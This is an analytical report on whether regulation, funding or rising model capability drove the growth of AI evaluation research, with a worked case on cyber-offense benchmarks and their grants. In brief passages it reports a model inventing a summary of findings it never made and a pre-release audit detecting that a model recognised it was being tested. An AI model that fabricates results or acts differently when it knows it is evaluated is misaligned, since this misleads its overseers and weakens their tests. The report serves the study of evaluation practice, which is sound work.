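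Better models helped to prompt the laws, so the timing of the laws also depends partly on capability. If researchers reacted to GPT-4 in March 2023 and took eight months to finish their tests, the tests would have appeared in November, just after the order. The regression would then attribute those tests to the order, even though they were a delayed response to GPT-4.

The index also depends on evaluation, because it can record progress only if someone has built tests hard enough to show it. A burst of new tests can therefore make measured capability rise faster. When tests saturate, measured progress slows just as new tests are most needed. Training compute doesn't depend on tests, but most developers keep it secret.

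Some analysts might prefer to compare evaluation with the amount of research on generative AI. *Brainrot* counts about 900 papers on generative AI at leading conferences in 2022 and about 9,000 in 2025. On its wide definition of safety papers, the number of safety papers per 100 generative-AI papers fell from about 67 to about 22. But the narrower count of safety papers, at three conferences, grew faster than the number of generative-AI papers.

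### Comparing subjects that laws treat differently

Models have improved at mathematics, programming and biology, but governments have asked for tests mainly where a model could cause harm. If capability drives evaluation, tests should have multiplied in all three subjects. If regulation drives it, tests for biological weapons should have grown faster than mathematics tests.

Suppose a developer ran 4 biology tests and 5 mathematics tests on its main model in 2022, then 12 biology tests and 10 mathematics tests on its main model in 2025. Mathematics tests doubled. If biology tests had also doubled, there would have been 8, so the other 4 need a different explanation. Regulation could explain them, but the developer might have run them anyway because it feared that its model would help someone make a weapon.

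A better comparison would use two dangers that worry developers equally, only one of which the law covers. Such pairs are hard to find because lawmakers have concentrated on much the same risks as companies. *Whose Safety?* observes that companies' safety frameworks converge on biological, chemical and similar weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. Programming isn't a clean comparison either, because some coding tests also measure skills that hackers use.

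The available counts are a poor basis for the comparison. *Whose Safety?* classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 11 whose main subject was dangerous-capability evaluation and one on biological risk. But it left out the conferences' datasets and benchmarks tracks, where many new tests would appear. System cards would be a better source if the analyst counts biology and mathematics tests for the same models.

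The growth of research on AI ethics suggests that legal interest alone is not enough to produce a surge in research. Discrimination in hiring and lending was illegal in many countries long before anyone regulated dangerous capabilities, and in 2021 the EU proposed rules for AI used in such decisions. *Whose Safety?* reports that papers on ethics rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or 3.8-fold, while all accepted papers rose 2.9-fold. Fairness stayed at about 40% of the ethics papers. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or about 38-fold.

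This is evidence against a strong version of regulatory pull, in which researchers study whatever governments regulate. It is much weaker evidence about legally required testing, because companies rarely publish their fairness audits as conference papers. Safety and ethics also had different donors, whose preferences could explain part of the gap.

### Interpretability as a placebo outcome

Interpretability research can serve as a placebo outcome for testing laws and evaluation grants, but not for model capability, because better models also give interpretability researchers more to study.

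*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts preprints that use specific terms from the field, such as "mechanistic interpretability". It found 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025.

| Series | Growth 2021–23 | Growth 2023–25 | Growth 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability preprints | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.5 times |
| All safety preprints | 2.5 times | 4.3 times | 10.9 times |
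| Submissions to the NeurIPS benchmarks track | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |

Interpretability and benchmark submissions grew at similar rates before 2023. If laws and evaluation grants had then greatly increased benchmark-building, benchmark submissions should have grown faster than interpretability submissions. Instead, interpretability submissions grew more than twice as much. A mechanical difference-in-differences estimate would imply that the laws and grants reduced benchmark-building by more than half, which is very hard to believe.

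A more likely explanation is that interpretability had a technical opportunity of its own. In 2024, Anthropic published a study that identified millions of concepts inside one of its models, and Google DeepMind released a large set of free tools for similar work. A good placebo has the same other causes as the outcome being studied, but after 2023 interpretability had some that benchmarks lacked.

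Safety preprints as a whole show a different pattern. From 2022 to 2024 they grew 62% more than interpretability preprints, but by 2025 the lead had shrunk to 10%. An analyst with data only through 2024 might have attributed the difference to the policies of 2023. An interpretability boom that came a year later than the rest of the field's would produce the same pattern.

A different dataset changes the result again. In the conference papers that *Whose Safety?* classified, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Those shares correspond to a 22-fold rise in these papers, from 19 to about 417, and a 58-fold rise in other safety papers, from 15 to about 865. The other papers therefore grew much faster than the placebo, but the growth rates are unreliable because the dataset has only 34 safety papers from 2020. Many of the other papers were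 also about training and defending models, not testing them.

Researchers moving between interpretability and evaluation also distort the comparison, and at least one organisation has encouraged such moves. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, deliberately reduced interpretability's share of its winter 2025 cohort of about 80 fellows and gave more places to evaluation and to work on overseeing and controlling models.

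Evaluation and interpretability research have also begun to overlap. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that Anthropic used an interpretability method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The method detected signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts. If developers need such methods for evaluation, a testing law could also increase interpretability research, and comparing growth in the two fields would understate the law's effect.

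### Looking for bursts after major releases

Capability rises smoothly on an index, but users get it in separate releases, so an analyst can use the release dates in an *event study*. The analyst counts new tests in each month before and after a major release and checks whether the number rises once people have had time to respond. If more capable models caused the growth, larger improvements should lead to more new tests, mainly in the subjects where the model improved most.

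OpenAI announced o3's score on FrontierMath at the end of 2024, and about seven months later Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, a harder set of problems. Epoch could have made it in response to o3 in that time, though it may have planned a harder set anyway. One case can't settle that, but a list of 20 large jumps in scores across different subjects could show whether harder tests usually follow.

New safety benchmarks also seem to have increased sharply in 2023. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey by Paul Röttger and colleagues in which roughly 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from that year. Another 15 datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. The increase followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 but overlapped with the first policies and grant calls.

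Event studies work best when releases are far apart. Developers now release important models so often that the year after one release includes many others, leaving few months without a release for comparison. The analyst can get around this by choosing a subject in which only some releases brought a large improvement. Outside testers sometimes see models before the public does, so the count should begin several months before each release.

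### What each cause predicts

The table compares the predictions with the counts available so far. Each prediction assumes that the cause in question did most of the work.

| Pattern | Regulation | Capability | Funders | Available counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks before 2023 | Few new ones | Many new ones as models improve | Few before the 2023 calls | Creation sped up in 2015–18 and slowed in 2020 |
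| Mathematics tests | Little growth | Harder tests soon after old ones saturate | Growth if a call covers them | FrontierMath in 2024, Tier 4 in 2025, saturated in 2026 |
| Biological-risk tests | Faster growth than in mathematics | Growth similar to mathematics | Faster growth if a call names them | One conference paper in 2020–25, with benchmarks tracks left out |
| Ethics research | Faster growth than AI research as a whole | Growth similar to AI research | Growth similar to AI research | 3.8-fold, against 2.9-fold for all papers, in 2020–25 |
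| Interpretability, 2023–25 | Slower growth than evaluation | Growth similar to evaluation | Slower growth than evaluation | 5.3-fold, against 2.0-fold for benchmark submissions |
| Timing of new tests | After official announcements | After major releases | After calls open and grants arrive | 46% of surveyed safety benchmarks date from 2023, with no monthly count |

The explanation based on more capable models fits the mathematics row best, and the early language benchmarks show that rapid growth was possible without regulation or the later grant calls. Both rows cover ordinary benchmarks, which universities can afford to build. Tests for biological weapons are closer to what governments asked for, but their counts are too small to support any of the explanations.

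Interpretability grew more than twice as fast as benchmark submissions, which none of the three causes would lead us to expect. This mostly shows that the comparison is poor, so the interpretability row rules out less than it seems to. Counting evaluation preprints each year with the same search method used for interpretability would at least remove the difference between preprints and conference submissions.

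The timing row would be the easiest to improve. Someone could look up the month when each safety benchmark in Röttger's survey first appeared and count those that came out before the White House commitments of 21 July 2023. Those benchmarks could hardly have been a response to the commitments or to anything later. Researchers who released benchmarks in the following few months could then say when they had started work on them.

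## Using what founders, funders and critics said about their reasons

Founders, funders and critics of evaluation organisations have written a good deal about why the work exists. Unlike counts of papers, their accounts are direct evidence about decisions, but people also write to recruit staff, please donors or win arguments. *Process tracing* is a method of testing a causal story against such documents. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and analysed in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses.

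One of Collier's examples is Nina Tannenwald's 1999 study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after the Second World War. Tannenwald argued that horror at the first bombs grew into a taboo that influenced later governments. She first had to establish from sources such as official documents and memoirs that people felt this horror, how widespread it was, and whether it amounted to a taboo. She could then weigh the taboo against rival explanations. Someone who thinks an expected law led people to found an evaluation organisation likewise has to show that the founders expected the law before asking whether that expectation motivated them.

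### Four kinds of test

Collier classifies evidence by whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive, and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that makes a hypothesis slightly more or less believable. One example is Apollo Research's *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem*, which links the organisation's expansion into the United States to the growing role of evaluations in international governance. This is consistent with the idea that regulation drove the expansion, but an organisation expanding for other reasons could easily have written the same thing.

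The White House commitments of July 2023 cannot explain how METR began. Beth Barnes, who led the team that became METR, was already looking for people to help test language models on 19 July 2022, when she published *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022). The hypothesis that the commitments led to METR's creation therefore fails a *hoop* test, which a true hypothesis must pass, though passing doesn't prove a hypothesis right.

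*Smoking-gun* evidence is enough to confirm a hypothesis, but its absence weakens the hypothesis only somewhat. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which announced Britain's AI institute, Sunak (2023) asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand, and said it was "instead" building the ability to evaluate models. This is strong evidence that Britain set up its institute as an alternative to early legislation.

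*Doubly decisive* evidence confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. An example would be minutes showing that a developer decided to close its testing team because it saw no danger in its models and had no outside money, then reversed the decision only because its lawyers pointed to the AI Act. Such evidence is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

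In a 2019 addendum, Collier warns that rival explanations don't always exclude one another, so even decisive evidence that regulation caused growth in AI evaluation wouldn't rule out more capable models or funding as causes.

### How far one document should change a belief

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, points out that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, in which evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

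new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose an analyst initially sees a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that expected regulation was decisive for an organisation's founding, meaning that the founders would not have started it otherwise. The analyst then finds a document that is six times more likely to exist if regulation was decisive than if it was not. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

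The result depends heavily on the ratio of six. That ratio could come from a 60% chance that founders moved by regulation would write such a document and a 10% chance that other founders would. If the second chance is 30%, the ratio is two, and the probability rises to 40% instead of 67%.

With the same starting odds and some invented chances, the four tests look like this:

| Test | Chance of passing if the hypothesis is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Probability after passing | Probability after failing |
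|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 83% | 19% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 94% | 2% |

A second document should count in full as evidence only if it is independent of the first. Two independent documents, each six times as likely to exist if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, would raise the probability from 25% to 92%. If the founders copied the second text from the first, it adds almost no evidence, and the probability stays near the 67% reached after the first document.

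### Apollo Research's assumptions

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) is unusually helpful because it lists eight assumptions behind the organisation's work. The first is that regulations will demand external, independent audits, and the second is that they will demand action after worrying results. If the assumptions are wrong, Apollo wrote, auditing may not be a good use of people's talent and time, or the strategy will have to change significantly.

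Apollo's theory of change lists regulation as one of seven assumptions. On the strongest reading, Apollo's founders would have done something else if they had not expected regulation, which would make that expectation a component cause of the organisation, in Rothman and Greenland's sense. But the same reading would make the other six assumptions component causes too, including that auditing won't be too expensive and that only a few organisations will be able to build the most powerful systems. A theory of change normally lists what has to go right, so founders who were mainly worried about more capable models could have written the same list.

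Apollo also hoped to help bring about regulation. It thought demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as superhuman hacking, might persuade policymakers to propose safety rules, and it listed lobbying for good regulation as an advantage of outside auditors. It acknowledged the risk that auditors would lobby for more regulation instead of better regulation. If founders expect a law partly because they plan to campaign for it, the law isn't simply outside pressure on them.

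The date also weakens the document as evidence. Apollo published it on 13 November 2023, more than five months after announcing its launch and two weeks after the American executive order, when regulation was prominent in the news. The launch announcement, which contained a shorter theory of change, is a better source for why the founders started Apollo. Emails or a funding application from before the launch would be better still.

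### The reasons given for METR and the British institute

When METR's founders advertised for staff in 2022, they wanted to find out how far models were from being dangerous and to create measurements that developers could use in commitments. A company might promise, for example, that once its models reached a certain level of capability, it wouldn't train a larger one until it had met a safety standard. In the advertisement, the founders didn't base their case for this work on a coming law.

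In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) proposed writing good standards before governments became heavily involved, persuading friendly developers to adopt them, and then asking governments to make them mandatory, so regulation was a goal of the work. Barnes also thought that asking whether a model could copy itself would have made little sense a few years earlier. By 2023, models could manage some of the steps. In one test, a model sensibly searched a file for a piece of text, found nothing, and then invented a summary of its findings. The talk is good evidence that capability growth was a cause, because it explains why testing for self-copying had become worthwhile.

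METR later credited its own work for the wide acceptance that developers should test whether models can replicate themselves, and cited the White House commitments as an example. If that is right, evaluation work helped shape a policy that later influenced evaluation. But METR made the claim on a recruitment page, where organisations tend to stress their successes. Drafts of the commitments, or an account by an official who wrote them, would show who introduced the subject of self-replication.

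The British documents suggest that more capable models increased evaluation by leading the government to demand it. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment" and described surprise at the speed of progress. The institute's mission was to minimise such surprises. It was not a regulator, but its research would inform regulation, so its tests still count as demand from regulation. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is part of the Cabinet Office and still describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks.

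Official statements also need checking against the record. Sunak's speech is good evidence of how he justified the institute, but a poor description of the field. He claimed that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. But ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and the government acknowledged in a paper published days after the speech that a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems.

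### Developers' first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each document described how the company would test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it would need if it found them.

All three frameworks came after the White House commitments, and Google DeepMind's came four days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish such frameworks. The timing is therefore consistent with regulatory pressure as a cause. But METR's founders had suggested tying commitments to measured capabilities a year before the White House commitments, and Anthropic thanked them for their help with its policy. The idea didn't come from government, although official attention may have led companies to adopt it sooner.

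At the Bletchley summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented his company's policy as a prototype for regulation. This fits Barnes's plan of developing standards voluntarily and making them law later. It could also mean that Anthropic wanted to shape a law it already expected. An early draft of the policy, with dated comments on why the company needed a policy, could help distinguish between these motives.

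Frameworks written to fulfil the Seoul promises count as regulatory pull unless a company had already planned one.

### How critics explain the same growth

Leicht argues that safety evaluation needs political support, both through rules that use test results, such as conditions for releasing a model, and through government grants and contracts for testers. Services that check for a narrower set of commercial risks can survive on ordinary customer demand. On this view, regulation matters most for tests of severe risks that customers have little reason to buy. But Leicht's argument is about what evaluation needs to succeed, and it doesn't show what made evaluation grow. Donors could have paid for years of testing without political support.

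Critics of Apollo have replied that the regulation it assumed does not exist. They argue that evaluation without binding rules helps developers with testing and publicity, and draws money and attention away from campaigns for such rules. Defenders answer that several AI laws exist, and that legislators can pass stricter ones more easily when capable testers are available.

The critics' claim is weaker than it was in 2023, because the EU now requires evaluation and has a code that covers outside testers. Apollo's second assumption has held up less well. Leicht found no jurisdiction that required new models to achieve specific evaluation results before release, although China's content tests come close to such a requirement.

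Other critics say funders like evaluation because it produces finished tests they can point to, while theoretical research may produce nothing tangible and policy work may change no policy. AI companies also use the tests, which lets funders see their money having an effect and stay on good terms with the companies. This explanation is openly speculative, but grant records could test it. Funders who value visible products should also favour datasets and software over theory in their other programmes. A scoring sheet that gave applicants extra marks for a usable product would be almost conclusive evidence.

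Some critics add that developers would build many of these tests anyway to measure their own progress. If so, funders' preferences could have affected who paid for the tests without increasing the total number. Another critic says evaluation research is unusually easy to start. That could explain some of the growth in papers without any change in laws or funders' preferences, though it doesn't alone explain why the growth came after 2022.

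### Expected laws that never arrive

The expectation of a law can increase AI evaluation even if the law never passes. For example, a donor may fund testers in 2023 to prepare for an audit law that legislators reject in 2025. The critics fairly question whether Apollo's plan would work, but their objection is little evidence of why people joined or funded the organisation.

In 2023, many people expected legislation. For example, Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, predicted on 31 July that the EU would soon pass a comprehensive AI law with worldwide effects. This shows that the expectation was reasonable, but not that any particular founder or donor acted on it.

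Another check is to look at what organisations do when hopes for a law fade. Apollo said that its strategy might have to change if its assumptions failed. In 2026 it moved towards a for-profit model, which it explained by growing market demand. The move fits such a change, but it is only weak evidence, because a successful organisation might have done the same after a strict audit law had passed.

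### Counting laws in the introductions to papers

Researchers often begin a paper by explaining why its subject matters, so an analyst could count how many introductions mention a law, an official order or regulation in general. The analyst should check the same sections of every paper and separate mentions that give a reason for the work from those that are only background.

Even careful coding of stated reasons can't separate causes that authors name together. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in their paper on internal audits at AI companies, mention rapid technical progress, extreme risk and growing regulatory scrutiny in their opening sentence. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations are becoming an important part of regulation as AI systems advance. A simple keyword count would attribute both papers to regulation, though the same sentences also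 mention capability.

Authors may cite a law that didn't prompt their work to show reviewers that the topic is important outside the university, or to repeat an argument from the funder's call for proposals. Some write the introduction last, after a new law has given them a convenient opening, and others copy the opening from earlier papers on the subject. Papers can also understate the government's role, since a team that designed a test under a government contract may publish it without mentioning the contract.

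Suppose 40 of 100 evaluation papers cite a law, and interviews show that 8 of those 40 and 3 of the other 60 would not have existed without it. Then the law caused 11 of the papers, but counting citations would attribute 40 to it.

An analyst could reduce this error by using mentions of laws in interpretability papers as a placebo outcome. If the share of papers mentioning a law rises from 10% to 40% in evaluation and from 5% to 20% in interpretability, both shares have quadrupled, and a general fashion for citing laws could explain much of the increase. For individual papers, the date of the first grant application or the first entry in the project's public code can be used as a hoop test. A law that nobody had proposed by then cannot be the reason the project began, even if the paper cites it prominently.

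## A worked case: benchmarks for cyber capabilities

Hacking benchmarks suit a small attribution study because regulation, funders and more capable models could each clearly have contributed to their growth. The 2023 US executive order on AI called for more of them, Open Philanthropy funded several, and models became much better at hacking. There are also few enough of these benchmarks to classify by hand.

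### Which benchmarks count

To be on the list, a benchmark must have been introduced in a public paper between January 2023 and August 2026, and it must test whether language models can attack computer systems or will help someone else do so. Its tasks must also have been new to AI testing, though they may have come from contests for humans. Later editions count as part of the original.

This rule leaves out tests of defensive skill, such as investigating an attack after it happens. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, finds fewer of these than tests of offensive skill. The rule also excludes the private tests of companies and governments, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a "meta-benchmark" that combines several others.

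How we count editions matters most for Meta's CyberSecEval. The list counts its four editions as one benchmark. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) dates the papers on the first three to between December 2023 and August 2024, and Meta released the fourth in 2025.

The ten benchmarks below are a sample. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduces one of them, cites at least three other 2025 benchmarks that would probably qualify.

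### Payers, laws and earlier tests

The oldest benchmark on the list is InterCode-CTF, which Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues introduced in *Language Agents as Hackers*. It consists of 100 challenges from a contest for high-school students, and two members of the team prepared them all in only six hours. GPT-4 solved 40 of them. The paper names no funder and cites no law.

Meta released CyberSecEval on 7 December 2023. It tests how often models write insecure code and how often they agree to help with an attack. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) found that seven models complied with an average of 53% of requests for such help. Its introduction cites no law and gives the shortage of work on cyber risk as a reason for the benchmark.

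*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 challenges from a university contest. GPT-4 solved less than 10% of the challenges in each category. Six sources supported the work, including research offices of the US Navy and Army and Britain's science department.

The table adds Cybench and six later benchmarks. A dash marks an entry left uncoded.

| Benchmark | First public | Who paid | Law or official activity cited | Complaint about earlier tests |
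|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Late 2023 | None named | None | No broad test existed |
| CyberSecEval | December 2023 | Meta | None in the introduction | Too few tests existed |
| NYU CTF Bench | June 2024 | Six public and university sources | Interest from British and American agencies | Narrow, and often needed human help |
| Cybench | August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | American order of 2023 | Too easy |
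| 3CB | October 2024 | – | Testing by governments | Official and company tests lacked transparency |
| CVE-Bench | First half of 2025 | Probably Open Philanthropy | – | – |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | – | – | Too small |
| DeepRed | April 2026 | – | – | Little known about realistic attacks |
| AgentCyberRange | June 2026 | – | – | Covered isolated skills |
| RangeBench | August 2026 | – | – | – |

Of the eight benchmarks with an entry in the last column, only Cybench followed a complaint that an earlier test was too easy. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that InterCode-CTF's tasks took its creators an average of 3.5 minutes to solve. Saturation therefore explains a smaller share of these benchmarks than of the mathematics benchmarks.

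Several of the other complaints still point to more capable models as a cause. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University in China, objects that public tests cover isolated skills but not how an intruder moves through a network. That gap hardly mattered when models failed at the isolated skills.

Official testing may also have led to some public benchmarks because officials kept their own tests private. The hacking tests of UK AISI and OpenAI were not open source, as Zhang and colleagues noted, so outsiders could not easily run them. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) makes a similar complaint about developers and governments in general.

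### Matching the benchmarks to grants

Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, publishes a short page on each award. All the awards below came from the $25 million benchmark call except Berkeley's, which came from the later call for capability evaluations.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Benchmark on the list | Did that benchmark's work begin before the award? |
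|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois | January 2024 | $800,000 | Probably CVE-Bench | Unclear |
| Stanford University | July 2024 | $2,937,000 | Cybench | Almost certainly |
| New York University | July 2024 | $2,077,350 | None | – |
| Daniel Kang, Illinois | April 2025 | $265,000 | None matched | – |
| UC Berkeley | June 2025 | $3,390,000 | Possibly CyberGym | Yes |
| University of Maryland | Not given | $1,721,079 | None matched | – |
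| Straumli, a testing firm | Not given | $400,000 | None matched | – |

Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the Stanford award to July 2024, and Zhang and colleagues announced Cybench on 19 August. Starting after the award would have left 27 people at most seven weeks to adapt 40 tasks, test eight models and write the paper, so they almost certainly started earlier.

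The call for proposals could still have prompted the project. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks came out after December 2023, so the team must have collected those after the call opened on 10 November. The team may have read the call, started work and received the money later. An analyst checking whether funding prompted a project should therefore compare the project's start date with the dates of both the call and the award.

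The New York grant shows how easily matching grants to benchmarks by name can go wrong. It went to New York University for a cyber benchmark, a description that seems to fit NYU CTF Bench. But that paper came out a month before the award and contains no acknowledgement of Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* also names different project leaders. In *Offensive Cyber Kill Chain Benchmark for LLM Evaluation*, one of them, Leader, describes the funded project as a defensive benchmark, so the project isn't on the list. An analyst who paired the grant with NYU CTF Bench would have credited Open Philanthropy with work that other people paid for.

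The effect of the Illinois grant is harder to judge. According to Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Foundation*, it paid for work on hacking benchmarks led by Daniel Kang, whose group released CVE-Bench about a year later. The leader, subject and timing are consistent with the grant having funded CVE-Bench, but only the paper's acknowledgements or Kang could confirm that. In early 2024, Kang's group was publishing studies of AI agents that hack websites, so it was probably working on the subject before the money arrived.

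Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* dates the Berkeley award to the month CyberGym came out. The award covers three years of work on a test of complete attacks, so it probably paid for research that came after CyberGym.

The six awards from the benchmark call total $8.2 million, about a third of the call's budget, but match at most two benchmarks on the list. Some of the other money paid for work the rule excludes, such as the defensive benchmark, and some projects may have been unfinished or published under names that are hard to trace.

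### The rise in models' hacking ability

In early 2024, leading models completed just over 10% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By late 2025, they completed 50%. The length of hacking task that models could do without help, measured by how long an expert would need, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimates that it doubled at least every eight months.

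| Year | The institute's measurements | New benchmarks on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tasks of under ten minutes early in the year | 2 |
| 2024 | Just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks early in the year | 3 |
| 2025 | 50% of apprentice-level tasks, and the first expert-level task | 2 |
| 2026, to August | Not covered | 3 |

The number of new benchmarks stayed about the same while models improved several times over. A fuller list might show growth, but this one gives no evidence that each improvement in their hacking ability led to more benchmarks.

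But the tasks became much harder. InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench took tasks from school and university contests, Cybench took them from professional contests, and CyberGym used flaws from real software. *RangeFactory* (2026) introduced RangeBench, which has 287 chains of attack steps, each set in four versions of a simulated network. The number of turns allowed per task also rose, from ten in InterCode-CTF to 15 in Cybench and 300 in RangeBench.

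CyberGym appeared about 18 months after InterCode-CTF. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every eight months, it grows almost fivefold in that time. By this rough calculation, a test as hard for the models of mid-2025 as InterCode-CTF was for GPT-4 would have needed tasks averaging about 17 minutes instead of 3.5.

Measured ability still depends on the test. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten realistic challenges in April 2026, and the best model completed an average of only 35% of the steps. Only tests that are still hard for models remain useful, so scores on those tests understate how much models have improved.

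### How many would have appeared anyway

The next step is to remove one cause at a time and ask which of the ten benchmarks would still have appeared by August 2026. A benchmark counts as doubtful if it has a real link to the cause but there is no proof that the cause was decisive. A benchmark with no sign of a link counts as one that would have appeared anyway.

**Without regulation**, InterCode-CTF would most clearly still exist, since it cost almost nothing and cites no law. Cybench is doubtful because its paper cites the American order. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* also explains that it came partly from a laboratory that applies data science to law and policy. CyberSecEval is doubtful because Meta released it five months after signing the White House commitments, although a company that makes coding models had its own reasons to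 check whether they write insecure code. The other seven would probably exist, so the estimate is 8 to 10 of the ten benchmarks.

**Without funder preference**, donors would have had the same money but would not have favoured evaluation. Cybench and CVE-Bench might not have been built, because Open Philanthropy paid for one and probably the other. Many of Cybench's team were students, who might have built a smaller version without the grant. Adams reports in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that Kang's group had another source of money. But the Schmidt Sciences programme also favoured evaluation, so its grant is evidence only of what might have happened without Open Philanthropy, not of what might have happened if no donor had favoured evaluation. The range is again 8 to 10.

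**Without capability growth**, the best models of 2022 would still be the best today. CyberSecEval would probably still have appeared, because it cites a 2022 study in which 40% of AI code suggestions were vulnerable. NYU CTF Bench might have appeared, because GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, solved a few of its challenges. InterCode-CTF probably would not have, because GPT-3.5 could not reliably produce commands that the test environment could run. The other seven are too hard for the models of 2022, and researchers learn little from a test that every model fails. That gives an estimate of 1 to 2 benchmarks out of ten.

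More capable models were therefore necessary for eight or nine of the ten benchmarks. Regulation and funder preference were each necessary for two at most. Cybench may have needed both of these as well as more capable models.

These counts give every benchmark equal weight, although their costs differ enormously. Leader asked donors for at least $2.85 million to build 25 to 40 attack scenarios and test models on them, which is at least about $71,000 per scenario. About five weeks before the deadline, the appeal had raised nothing. Two people made InterCode-CTF in an afternoon, but nobody could build a realistic network that way. Funders probably matter more for the harder tests that better models require, and a count of benchmarks does not show this.

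### Recoding the doubtful cases

A *sensitivity check* repeats a calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. Here, it means moving benchmarks from "would have appeared" or "would not have appeared" to "doubtful".

NYU CTF Bench and 3CB have weak links to regulation. Britain's science department, which then housed the AI institute, helped pay for NYU CTF Bench and may have wanted it for official testing. 3CB was partly a response to government tests. NYU CTF Bench also has a weak link to funder preference if the British money was an open grant, as does CyberGym if its team had the Berkeley grant in mind. The link to more capable models is uncertain for InterCode-CTF and Cybench, which might have been published even if almost every model had failed.

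A stricter check also treats missing entries as doubtful. Five benchmarks have no coded funder, and CVE-Bench's funder is only probable. Apart from 3CB, these benchmarks have no coded law either.

| Coding | Survive without regulation | Survive without funder preference | Survive without capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8–10 | 8–10 | 1–2 |
| Weak links become doubtful | 6–10 | 6–10 | 1–4 |
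| Missing entries become doubtful too | 1–10 | 2–10 | 1–4 |

The result for capability is the most robust because it depends on what the models of 2022 could do, so learning who paid for a benchmark would not change it. The strictest ranges for regulation and funders are so wide that they are almost useless. Someone could narrow them in an afternoon by reading the acknowledgements and introductions of six papers, which would be worth doing before arguing about the harder cases.

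Changing the counterfactual matters as much as changing the codes. Holding models at their 2022 level changes the world much more than removing a few laws does. Suppose instead that progress had stopped with GPT-4 in March 2023. InterCode-CTF, CyberSecEval and NYU CTF Bench would probably all have appeared. Cybench, 3CB and CVE-Bench would be doubtful, because GPT-4 might have done just well enough to make them worthwhile. Three to six of the ten benchmarks would then have appeared without further progress. Capability would still be necessary for at least four, twice the most that the original coding allows for regulation or funders.

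The result also depends on the inclusion rule. If each edition of CyberSecEval counted separately, there would be 13 benchmarks, four of them Meta's. Those four and Cybench might not have been built without regulation, so the share that would have been built anyway would be between 62% and 100%, instead of between 80% and 100%.

### Why the result does not carry over to official and company testing

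These ranges apply to public benchmarks, most of which came from research teams. Without regulatory demand, none of the tests that UK AISI runs to inform ministers would exist. Some of its staff might have tested models elsewhere, but the InterCode-CTF case doesn't help estimate how many.

CyberSecEval is the only benchmark on the list that a major developer built. Developers can do the testing that the EU now requires without publishing a new benchmark.

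The list also leaves out how often anyone uses each benchmark. Anthropic, UK AISI and its American counterpart have all used Cybench. UK AISI normally repeats each task ten times for each model. If it ran all 40 Cybench tasks that way on 30 models, it would make 12,000 attempts on this benchmark alone.
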